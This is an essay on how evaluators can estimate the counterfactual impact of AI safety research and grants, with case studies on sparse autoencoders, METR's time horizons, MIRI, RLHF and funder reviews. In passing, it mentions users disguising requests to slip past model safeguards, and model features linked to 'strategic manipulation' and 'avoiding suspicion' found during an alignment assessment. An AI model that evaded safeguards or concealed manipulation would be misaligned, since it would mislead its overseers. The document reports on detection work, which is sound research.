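Citations are the easiest evidence of influence to gather, and an evaluator can compare the counts of several groups in an afternoon. A paper that nobody has cited after three years probably changed little. But an author who cites a paper may have used it, criticised it or just added it to a list of background reading. Counts also depend on where a group publishes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts much of its research on the inner workings of models on its own website, where citation databases can miss it. These databases cover forum posts even less well.

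Adoption by an AI developer is stronger evidence, because a developer with other options thought the method was worth spending staff time and computing power on. Adoption doesn't show that the method made any model safer, or how soon the developer would have built its own version.

Of the three, only testimony from adopters can address the counterfactual directly. It is most credible when it comes from a rival, who has a reason to keep the credit, and when it is specific about what the rival was doing before and what changed. A statement that somebody's work was "inspiring" is weaker evidence, because such praise is easy to give in a small field where authors review each other's drafts.

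### Other people working on the same idea

The search for independent versions matters because duplicates are common in science. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that discoveries are usually made by several people independently, as calculus was by Newton and Leibniz, and that discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need explaining. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries, 179 of which involved two discoverers and the rest three or more.

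Merton pointed out that many discoveries look unique only because a rival saw the result in print and stopped working on it. An evaluator who finds no competing paper therefore can't conclude that nobody else was close to the same result. She has to look for abandoned drafts, remarks in acknowledgements and people who say they were working on the problem.

His sample can't show how often someone else would have made a discovery, because he collected cases in which someone else did. And even if someone else would eventually have produced every result, they might have done so too late. A five-year delay hardly matters to the history of calculus, but it would matter a lot for a safety method that people need before AI systems become dangerous.

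### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are a good test of the method because three groups published on them within ten months and left an unusually full record of their contacts. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to study what happens inside a language model. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

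A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It is a small network that takes the model's internal activity, a list of numbers *x*, and rebuilds it from a large dictionary of candidate features, using as few of them as possible. Training minimises

**‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁**

where *x̂* is the rebuilt activity, *c* lists how strongly each feature is active, and α sets the penalty for using many features. If the method works, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as legal language or apostrophes.

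The idea of applying sparse autoencoders to superposition first appeared in public in December 2022, in a forum post by three researchers at Conjecture, a small AI safety company in London. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey, Millidge and Braun (2022) built artificial data from known features, twice as many as there were dimensions, and were slightly surprised to find that the autoencoder recovered them. When they tried the method on a small language model, the results looked different enough from those on artificial data that they couldn't tell whether it had worked. They published early so that others could build on the method in parallel.

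*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) then showed that the method worked on small public models. Its features scored higher on an automated test of interpretability than those from older techniques, although the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. Bricken and colleagues, all at Anthropic, studied a simpler model in much more depth. They extracted 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons after training on 8 billion samples of its activity.

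| Date | Step | Group |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Study of superposition lists dictionary methods among three possible remedies | Anthropic |
| December 2022 | Autoencoder recovers known features from artificial data | Conjecture |
| April 2023 | Tentative results on a tiny language model | Sharkey |
| Mid-2023 | Replication of the artificial-data result, with public code | independent researchers |
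| September 2023 | Interpretable features in small public language models | Cunningham and colleagues |
| 4 October 2023 | Detailed study of a one-layer model | Anthropic |

These were not separate discoveries in Merton's sense. The Conjecture researchers were responding to Anthropic's study of superposition, and they thanked Trenton Bricken for comments on their draft. Bricken later replicated their result at Anthropic, according to the public replication, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. Anthropic credits him as the person who first implemented sparse autoencoders there and argued for them. Sharkey, who had moved to Apollo Research by then, is an author of the September paper, which states that it builds on his earlier work. Anthropic thanked Cunningham and three of his co-authors for comments on the October paper.

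Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic write that Sharkey's group deserves credit for focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was exploring them as one of several approaches. This is the most useful testimony because it is specific and comes from people who had a reason to keep the credit for themselves. It also means that Anthropic was already looking at the method, which limits the credit due to Sharkey's group.

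### How long the field would have waited

Without the September paper, the field would have waited at most about five weeks for Anthropic's demonstration that the method works on a language model. The paper also contributed evidence from models with many layers, which Anthropic's single-layer study couldn't provide. Bricken and colleagues cited that evidence as a reason to think the method would work on larger models.

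It is harder to estimate how long the field would have waited without the Conjecture post. Anthropic published ten months later, so if its work was fully independent, the wait would have been at most ten months. But if Bricken argued for autoencoders because of what he had read in Conjecture's draft, Anthropic might have spent longer on other dictionary methods without it, and the wait could have been more than ten months.

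Several facts suggest the lead was short. Sharkey and his colleagues mention talking to other researchers who were already working on the problem. The mathematics dates from the 1990s, and others had already used it on neural networks. Cunningham and colleagues note that Yun and co-authors had applied a similar technique to a language model in 2021. The strongest evidence for a longer lead is that nobody had combined these pieces in this way for years, although anyone could have done so.

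A range of 2 to 12 months seems defensible, with more weight on the lower half. Anthropic could narrow it by checking its experiment logs for when Bricken first trained a sparse autoencoder and what the team was planning then. The range covers only Conjecture's contribution. Much of the credit for the timing belongs to Anthropic's 2022 study, which explained why such a method was needed and prompted Conjecture's work.

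### What a few months are worth

Suppose a method saves the field 20 researcher-months for every month it is available, and a small group publishes it 3 months before anyone else would have. The group's counterfactual impact is 20 × 3, or 60 researcher-months. If the method stays useful for five years, it saves 1,200 researcher-months in total, but the field would have saved 1,140 of those anyway. A group that claims all 1,200 overstates its impact by a factor of twenty.

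This calculation assumes that the savings are the same every month, but in practice few people use a new method at first. If use grows steadily instead, so that the savings rise from zero to 40 researcher-months per month over the five years, the total is still 1,200. The value of a three-month lead then depends on why use grows.

The gain from publishing a method three months earlier depends on why its use grows. If use grows because people need time to learn the method, publishing earlier keeps the field three months ahead for the whole period. The gain is the final three months of heavy use, or 117 researcher-months. If use grows because the field itself is expanding, a method published three months later would be just as widely used from then on. The delay would lose only the first three months, when hardly anyone would have used the method, so the gain is 3 researcher-months.

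So the same lead can be worth almost forty times as much in one case as in the other. Late adopters can give an evaluator some evidence of which case applies. If most of them had worked in the field for years before adopting the method, learning time probably limited its spread, whereas if most had only just joined, the limit was probably the size of the field.

### When the method turns out to be worth less

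The savings per month are also uncertain, and people's views of them can change. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. An evaluator tracing Conjecture's influence that year would have found one of the world's largest AI developers building a research programme on the method.

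In March 2025 the same team announced that it was lowering the priority of this research. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, had tested whether the features helped to detect users with harmful intentions, including users who disguised their requests to get past the model's safeguards. They compared the features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt it had not seen. A classifier using a single feature couldn't fit the training examples, and one using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

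Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had over-invested in the method, though they planned to keep using it for some purposes, such as finding flaws in datasets. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, from another group, describes similar experiences, in which promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough alternative to compare them with.

Later work cast doubt on the scores that had made the features look meaningful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values and compared it with a fully trained one. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained one, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues had found that their features had a clear advantage over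 random directions, but a partly random autoencoder is a much harder baseline to beat because its other parts are still trained on the data.

These critiques also show that citation counts can mislead, because they include papers that criticise the work they cite. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers (2025)* reports that the usual quality scores are about the same for a trained model and for one with random weights, which has learned nothing. It cites the Conjecture post in its first paragraph, so it would be counted as another success for Conjecture despite being a critique.

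The method is nevertheless still in use. In December 2025, nine months after the negative results, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) released sparse autoencoders and related tools for every size of its Gemma 3 models. Producing them required storing about 110 petabytes of data. Anthropic experimented with using autoencoder features in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outsider's summary of Anthropic's methods, reports that the company also used them on Claude Mythos Preview and found features for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

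In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies and concluded that how useful the autoencoders' features are depends on the task and on what they are compared with. In one test of steering a model towards a chosen language, a simpler method scored 84.5 and the autoencoder scored 42.3. They warn that the two methods used different layers, so the gap may not be due to the autoencoder itself. They also argue that a feature can be useful for controlling a model even if the explanation of what it represents is wrong.

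The evidence that other researchers took up Conjecture's method is excellent, but the evidence that the method was valuable is mixed. If it had been a pure waste of time, introducing it earlier might even have done harm, depending on how its faults were discovered. If the field needed a fixed amount of experience with the method to find them, an earlier start would have meant an earlier end and no extra waste. But if the faults came to light on a fixed date, perhaps because only a large developer could test for them, a head start would have added to the waste. For example, if the method took up 20 researcher-months each month that could have gone to something better, a three-month head start would have wasted 60 researcher-months.

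An evaluation of Conjecture at the end of 2024 would have valued its contribution much more highly than one six months later, even though the work was the same. Nobody has shown that the method was a waste.

### METR's time horizons

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) had an influence of a different kind, on how people measure progress. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the tasks to AI models. They fitted a curve to each model's results, which in simplified form is

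**P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is *h*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Adoption was fast and easy to document. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, extrapolated the trend to estimate when AI could take over programming. OpenAI included a METR evaluation with a time horizon in its safety documentation for GPT-5 in August. The UK government's AI Security Institute used a similar measure for hacking tasks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* used task length to describe progress in programming.

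An evaluator looking for independent versions would find that the idea predates METR's paper, but would find no equivalent measurement. In 2023 Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, proposed classifying AI systems by whether they outperform human experts who have a given amount of time. METR's contribution was to measure this, which meant paying skilled people to work through hundreds of tasks. Later versions, such as a study of hacking tasks by the independent researcher Sean Peters, borrowed METR's method, so they are evidence of its influence but little evidence of how soon someone else would have thought of it.

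Other organisations could have done similar work. The AI Security Institute was already testing models on hacking tasks and had experts who could time them, and Epoch AI, a research group, built an index in 2025 that combines many existing benchmarks into a single score. Without METR, something similar would probably have appeared within a year or two. Until then, forecasters would have had fewer alternatives than this suggests, because the second forecasting method in *AI 2027* started from another METR benchmark.

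Any test of this kind also has a limited life, since models eventually complete even its longest tasks, so having it a year earlier is a large part of its total value. The measure's effect on safety is less clear. Seeing the trend may lead governments to prepare sooner, but it may also lead investors to put more money into AI.

### MIRI and the sign of an influence

People disagree about whether the influence of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did good or harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the institute in 2000, under another name, to build advanced AI. He soon came to believe that such a system would be extremely dangerous by default, and the institute turned to making it safe when very few others were working on the problem.

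MIRI's supporters claim that it created the field. Yudkowsky's writing brought many of the first researchers into AI safety, and his ideas appear throughout the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide audience. He also founded the forum LessWrong. Open Philanthropy reviewed the quality of MIRI's own research, which is a separate question from whether MIRI created the field.

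Sceptics doubt that the field needed MIRI. The mathematician I. J. Good had written about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and films about murderous computers reached far more people than any institute did. They also argue that companies want reliable products and would have paid for much of today's safety research anyway. These are good arguments that someone would have raised the alarm without MIRI, but weaker arguments that it would have happened as early. A field that began in 2015, when AI was already advancing quickly, would have had fewer experienced people by the time governments and companies wanted to hire them.

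MIRI's critics say its warnings helped start or speed up the race between AI laboratories. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met Peter Thiel, an early investor in their company DeepMind, through MIRI's 2010 Singularity Summit. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in the subject, helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

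Altman knew first-hand about OpenAI's founding, so his statement is better evidence about that than about DeepMind's funding. But he was also teasing a prominent critic, and his statement needs as much scrutiny as a grateful alumnus's. Without the introduction to Thiel, DeepMind might have found another investor. Money for AI became much easier to raise after 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by wide margins, so the introduction may have saved DeepMind a year or two at most.

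Supporters and critics tend to apply the counterfactual test selectively. A supporter may argue that MIRI's warnings were decisive in building the safety field but that the AI race would have happened anyway, and a critic may argue the reverse. Both effects came largely from persuading talented people that very powerful AI was possible and important. If other events would soon have persuaded them, MIRI deserves less credit for the field and less blame for the race.

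In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano faced the same problem with his own work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which he helped develop at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model trains to produce answers that the second scores highly.

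He counts it as progress because it gave researchers a simple way to train models on tasks that have no automatic score. They could then move on to harder problems, such as supervising work that people can't judge for themselves. His critics think it did harm by making chatbots more useful and therefore more profitable. They point to ChatGPT, which used the technique and whose success in late 2022 brought a surge of investment.

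Christiano replied that the technique had so far had little effect on profits, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He argued that as the technique became more valuable, it also became more certain that somebody else would have developed it. He attributed much of ChatGPT's success to its being easy for the public to use.

Christiano's argument about replaceability is sound, but it also reduces the credit due for the technique. If companies would soon have developed it for commercial reasons, safety researchers would soon have had it too, so the benefit is limited to what they did with it in the meantime. Christiano was also judging his own work, although he publicly set out the case against it, which is unusual.

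Speeding up AI development even slightly can outweigh a useful result. Suppose the method that arrives 3 months early and saves 60 researcher-months also brings dangerous AI forward by a week. If 1,000 people work on safety, the field loses about 230 researcher-months of preparation, nearly four times what the method saved. The two effects balance if the method brings dangerous AI forward by a little under two days. No evaluator could detect an effect that small, so when research also makes AI more capable, evaluators may be unable to tell whether its impact was good or bad.

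### Removing a contributor

Nobody can observe how AI safety would have developed without MIRI or Conjecture. The closest evidence comes from studies of what happens after a leading scientist dies unexpectedly. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) followed the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died early. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover.

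*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied the deaths of 452 leading scientists and found that people who had never worked with the dead scientist published about 8 per cent more in the field afterwards. Their papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge these scientists while they were alive.

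An organisation can therefore help everyone who works with it and still hold back other approaches. Smith and colleagues describe a similar problem when they remark on over-investment in sparse autoencoders. But the comparison between the life sciences and AI safety is loose, because the life sciences have many laboratories ready to take up neglected work, while in 2005 hardly anyone outside MIRI could have replaced it. A scientist's death also prevents only their future work, and their published ideas stay in circulation.

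Sparse autoencoder research offers a similar case on a small scale, because Conjecture did little more on the method after its first post. In *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, Sharkey (2023) wrote in April that the team had had little time for the project, and by the middle of that year all three researchers had left the company. The original code was proprietary, so outsiders had to write their own. Within five months of Sharkey's update, Cunningham and colleagues had shown that the method worked on real language models. Conjecture was evidently replaceable once it had published the idea, but this case can't show how long the idea would have taken to appear without it.

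## Funders' reviews of past grants

Funders have evidence about small organisations that isn't available in published papers or alumni surveys, and most of it stays private. They read applications, in which groups describe their plans and sometimes what they would do without the money. They also speak to referees, see unpublished results from earlier grants, and often know which other funders have refused a group or are about to fund it.

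### What a grantmaker can see

*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) describes anonymised cases from the Long-Term Future Fund and other grantmakers. In one, an academic applied for funding for what they described as a new line of research. Nobody at the fund knew the area, so Linch found a scientist in a neighbouring field, who said it was a common line of inquiry there. This was evidence that the work was replaceable, which an outsider who read only the finished papers would probably have missed.

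In other cases, the fund had paid for earlier work and received no results and no explanation, or another funder had privately warned that a project's leader was not competent. Some donors told one of Linch's colleagues that they had funded projects because they were confident the fund would support them anyway and because they could pay faster. The fund had already rejected several of those projects.

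Those donors may have made a large difference to whether the projects went ahead, but a better-informed funder didn't want to fund them. Suppose that 100 of 300 proposals are good, and a careful funder accepts 80 of the good ones and 40 of the bad ones. That leaves 20 good proposals and 160 bad ones, so a donor who picks one at random has a one in nine chance of finding a good one. If she finds one, she deserves nearly all the credit for funding it. But a donor who considers only projects that nobody else will fund is choosing from the group with the lowest average quality.

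A funder can also refuse a grant by mistake, or because of priorities that the next donor doesn't share. Linch admits to worrying about one grantee and later concluding that the worries were unfounded. Another funder had already paid that grantee, apparently without making the same checks.

Funders have several reasons not to publish their reasoning. Referees speak in confidence, and explaining hundreds of refusals takes time. A published rejection can embarrass an applicant who has little power to respond, and it can lead other funders to copy what was only one person's opinion. Some successful applicants want privacy too. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the fund paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, and that 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million, asked it not to publish reports on their grants.

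The fund accepted 37.4 per cent of applications in that period, so it must have turned down roughly 550. Its managers score applications from −5 to +5 and approve those whose average score passes a threshold. The fund therefore has the records for a near-miss study of its own grants, like those economists have done of science funding.

### An outside review of the Long-Term Future Fund

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Sempere tried to find out how much an outsider could learn without such records. He looked at grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, whose recipients had had at least two years to produce something. He searched briefly for each grant on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and consulted few other people. He left out five grants totalling $195,000 because of perceived conflicts of interest, and sorted the other 23, totalling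 $803,650, into five classes.

| Outcome | Grants | Funding | Share of funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |

The success rate is very uncertain because Sempere found little information on the six grants in the last row. Eleven of the 23 grants (48 per cent) did at least as well as expected, and the share would be 74 per cent if all six of these did too. The six were also larger than the rest, averaging about $48,000 against $30,000. Sempere first took the lack of information as a sign of failure, but he then followed up some of the grants and found that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

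Sempere classified the grants by comparing their results with expectations, not with what would have happened without the funding. He told a commenter that he had asked whether each grant achieved the purpose given in the fund's published reasons, or something similarly valuable. A project can pass that test even if another donor would have funded it or the grantee would have done the work unpaid.

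The two grants that Sempere describes in detail show how much the two standards can differ. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had been getting about 20,000 views each, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected and put its cost at about 7 cents a view, assuming one such grant a year. But Miles was already making videos and earned about $12,000 a year from supporters. If he would have made six of the nine anyway, each additional view cost three times as much, a little over 20 cents. Sempere thought that even 30 cents would be cheap, so the grant may still have been worthwhile. He considered it hard to measure whether viewers became researchers or donors.

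Vyacheslav Matyuhin received $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow, and Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected. Matyuhin says the grant kept the centre running until 2020, when it became financially independent. If he is right, the evidence that this grant made a difference is stronger than the evidence for Miles's grant, even though Sempere rated it lower.

Sempere also noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better. He suggested a model in which people first work for free and get paid once they have shown they can do the work. A fund using this model will have a better success rate, but people willing to work for free are the most likely to have continued without a grant.

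Some grants can succeed without producing any outputs for a reviewer to find. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) gave money to Ought, a nonprofit applying alignment ideas to practical problems, partly because Ought depended on two sources for almost all its funding. The fund believed that Ought lacked suitable recruits more than money. The grant could have succeeded by making Ought less dependent on those two sources, even if it led to no additional research.

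Sempere shared his verdicts on individual grants with some of the fund's managers but didn't publish them. He thought that most grantees who failed had probably taken reasonable risks, and that a mistaken public verdict could do them disproportionate harm. He was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done a similar review.

### Expert reviews of MIRI

Experts can judge the quality of an organisation's work, while a web search can only find it. In 2016, Open Philanthropy used experts to assess MIRI, whose research it considered especially hard to evaluate. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. They came from its "agent foundations" programme, which used mathematics to study how a highly reliable reasoning system might work. Four were about how such a system should assign probabilities to mathematical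 statements it doesn't have time to prove.

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what another recruit would add. This made the review more useful for deciding on a grant, but less suitable for judging MIRI's whole record. The request also kept out older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, one of the reviewers.

Open Philanthropy had two of its four technical advisers review each of the four written papers, and it commissioned further reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result, logical induction, was still unpublished and confidential, so only Christiano and Open Philanthropy staff member Daniel Dewey reviewed it, after hearing MIRI present it. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's programme, and the advisers and staff then discussed their impressions for a day.

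Overall, reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summarised its advisers' view by comparing the output with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. One paper was an exception, since its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. Another paper got very mixed reviews.

The advisers disagreed more about whether the programme mattered. They generally didn't think solving its problems would be crucial to reducing risk, though some thought it could help. They largely agreed that the programme was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative systems within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about the subject the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI attributed part of the disagreement to its own pessimism about aligning advanced AI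 without more principled methods than current machine learning.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the poor reviews were only weak evidence against progress. Suppose the chance of a poor review was 80 per cent if MIRI had made progress and 95 per cent if it hadn't. Someone who began with even odds on progress should then lower their estimate only to 46 per cent. But any organisation can say that its critics would need longer to understand its work. MIRI (2016) did make a testable claim when it argued that two of the poorly received papers had led directly to logical induction, a more significant result that it would soon publish.

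Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after considering amounts from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The largest amount would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy made the grant partly for what the money would add, such as more researchers and support for work that conventional funders were unlikely to pay for. It also wanted to reward MIRI for describing the alignment problem early and to compensate it for the time its staff had spent on the review. It chose the amount partly to signal its attitude. The size of the grant is therefore a poor guide to how much Open Philanthropy valued MIRI's next year of work.

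A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It attributed the change largely to a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety (Open Philanthropy, 2017). It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. Its advisers' opinions, taken together, still left it sceptical that MIRI's research was valuable.

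How much one favourable review should count depends on how many people Open Philanthropy had asked. If each of ten experts has a 10 per cent chance of being enthusiastic about mediocre work, the chance of finding at least one enthusiast is 65 per cent. But Open Philanthropy was by then asking whether the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, rather than whether it was probably valuable. One well-qualified enthusiast is better evidence that the research had such a chance than that most experts are wrong.

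In 2016, Open Philanthropy wrote that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for MIRI after two or three years without a stronger case for the research. In 2019, it granted MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years, though it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. The favourable review may have been the stronger case it wanted, but neither decision tested what MIRI's research had changed. The reviewers judged the papers' quality and relevance, which don't show how long others would have taken to produce them.

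### Hits-based giving and lists of successes

Giving MIRI a large grant against the balance of expert opinion makes sense under hits-based giving, which means funding many risky projects and expecting a few large successes to justify them all. A funder with this strategy can tolerate a low success rate. Sempere found his own rough estimate of a 30 to 40 per cent success rate disappointing, but accepted that it might reflect the right amount of risk. One commenter thought results this good meant the fund was taking too little risk. The success rate alone can't show who is right, because a single grant may have produced nearly all of the value.

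Whether the strategy has worked depends on the total:

**Σ cⱼvⱼ > B + H**

Here *vⱼ* is the value of each success, *cⱼ* is the share of that value that would not have happened without the grant, *B* is the good the whole budget would have done elsewhere, and *H* is any harm from bad grants.

Manifund uses this reasoning when it claims that a few successes can prove its programme worthwhile. The programme gives individual "regrantors" budgets to distribute. Manifund values its stake in Timaeus at $7.6 million and argues that this alone would repay the $5.2 million the programme has distributed. That holds only if *c* is above 68 per cent. If there was an even chance that another donor would have funded Timaeus just as soon, Manifund can credit the programme with only $3.8 million of the stake's value, and the other grants have to make up the difference.

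Supporters of the approach disagree about the harm term. In a discussion of Linch's examples, Austin Chen of Manifund compared grants for reducing long-term risks to early investments in start-ups, where missing one huge success is worse than backing 99 failures. Jeff Kaufman replied that an investor can lose only her stake, but a grant can do harm by funding clumsy outreach or the careless release of dangerous information. Chen agreed that the answer depends on the numbers. If one project in 100 is worth 1,000 units, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing, the total is 600. If two are worth 1,000 each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, the total is −1,000. Chen's intuition was that the best projects do more good than the worst do harm, but nobody has measured this for AI safety.

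Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) also presents its record through successes. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) claims that the organisation "jumpstarted" AI safety from 2015 and that its early bets have compounded. The main example is a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a side project by some students connected with Stanford, which became MATS. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The letter cites MATS's own report that over 80 per cent of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, discloses that his wife joined MATS in December.

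Berger supports the claim that the grant mattered by noting that very few philanthropists took AI risks seriously at the time. Finding $250,000 elsewhere in 2019 would indeed have been hard, since the Long-Term Future Fund's grants in Sempere's sample averaged about $35,000, although a five-person course could perhaps have started on less. But the alumni figure includes people who would have entered the field anyway. Berger is more careful about a malaria vaccine on the same list of successes. He writes that one of his staff, who had co-invented it as a student, deserves much more credit than his organisation's later funding.

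The successes that Manifund and Coefficient Giving selected don't show how often each funder's grants fail. Suppose one funder makes 20 grants of $100,000, another makes 200 grants of the same size, and each has five successes. Their published lists could look the same, although the first funder spent $400,000 per success and the second spent $4 million. Older funders will also have longer lists because more of their grants have had time to succeed. Failures are harder to notice, since a group that closes stops updating its website and has no reason to write about the grant.

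A full list of grants corrects this survivorship problem. Manifund asked an AI model to rank its best regrants and used the ranking to choose most of its examples. It links to both the ranking and a dashboard of every regrant it has made, so anyone can check what the ranking left out. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database let an outsider look up a $100,000 grant from July 2022 for a video game about switching off an AI. Almost two years after the grant, the outsider could find no mention of the game online, and the fund's evaluator replied that he probably wouldn't make the grant again. One failure is no better evidence about a hits-based fund than one success, but a reader with the whole list can count both.

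### Whether another funder would have paid

Even with a full list, someone has to estimate *c* for the successes. The best evidence comes from before the grant, when neither side knew how it would turn out. Manifund has such evidence for a $7,200 grant made in October 2023 to Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness. The regrantor, Joel Becker, recorded that Long was unsure whether to ask for support at all. The money let Long spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. He founded Eleos AI a year later, and it has raised more than $2 million. He might have founded it from a university post, but there is at least a record of what he would otherwise have done that autumn.

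Manifund claims that its $2,500 grant was the first funding for Neuronpedia, which builds tools for studying the inside of AI models. Being first is weaker evidence of counterfactual impact, because another donor may have been ready to fund the project a month later. An evaluator could ask the grantee which applications to other funders were pending, and ask those funders what they had decided before they heard about the grant.

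A funder can sometimes see exactly what its money will change. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* says that Open Philanthropy's representatives attended the meeting that chose the winners of a research competition. They focused on the proposals that their money would affect, and decided that $1,186,000 would be enough to fund all those the panel considered strongest. They could not publish the rejected proposals, so people who were not at the meeting cannot check the choice of which to fund.

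Paying for something that another funder would have covered is not always a waste. If *q* is the chance that the other funder would have paid, *V* is the value of the project, and *W* is the value of whatever that funder does with the money it saves, the grant adds

**(1 − q)V + qW**

If *V* is 10 units and *q* is 80 per cent, the grant's impact depends mostly on how the other funder uses its savings. The grant adds 6.8 units if the savings go to work worth 6 units, and 2.8 if they go to work worth 1 unit.

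In *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, Townsend (2023) tried to check whether Longview Philanthropy, which runs the fund, coordinates well with other donors, because the fund acknowledges that they would have paid for many of its projects. He found references to Longview agreeing grant sizes and sharing its reasoning with another funder, but didn't check detailed examples. He saw only one case in which Longview had thoroughly considered a grant and not funded it. His employer, Giving What We Can, had started the fund and written its publicity, a conflict of interest he discloses at the start. He recommended the fund mainly because its process seemed sound, rather than because he had measured its results.

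A funder's rules can also determine what a small donor's money adds. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) notes that Open Philanthropy usually avoids providing more than half of a group's budget, to help funders coordinate and to keep the group independent. If it always paid exactly half, each extra dollar from anyone else would bring in another from Open Philanthropy. But the size of a fixed three-year grant can't change until renewal, so a donation would bring in no extra money from Open Philanthropy before then.

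A donor cannot assume that a large funder will pay for every project it likes. A former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving has said he regularly saw promising proposals wait too long or fail because nobody had time to assess them properly.

### The dispute over public evaluation

Some applicants complain that funders don't tell them the standards they are judged by. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'*, a 2025 attempt to evaluate donation opportunities for Manifund, quotes the director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, as saying he didn't know what criteria Open Philanthropy used when it refused to fund him. Open Philanthropy had told the group that its counterfactual impact fell short of the bar for political advocacy, but gave no estimate of that impact and didn't say where the bar was. The director wants funders to use written rubrics that award points for stated achievements,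 as government programmes for homeless people do.

The director has an obvious interest in the matter, but a rubric would at least force a funder to say what it values. One grantmaker told him that groups would try to raise their scores by, for example, holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. He answered that a funder could score the quality of meetings too. A harder problem, also present in his account, is that grantmakers in AI policy get little feedback about which projects reduce risk, whereas a homelessness programme can check whether people are sleeping in proper beds. A rubric for AI safety would make decisions more consistent, but it wouldn't show that the scores measured anything important.

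Funders may be doing more analysis than they publish. Ryan Kidd of MATS said that Coefficient Giving has investigated his programme's impact several times in great detail but never released the results. He argued that these investigations could be better than an independent study, because Coefficient Giving employs most of the people who are good at this work. Critics replied that choosing grants is a different skill from measuring impact, and that other fields prefer independent evaluation for good reason. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be better still, and said he would fund one if he didn't have a conflict of interest.

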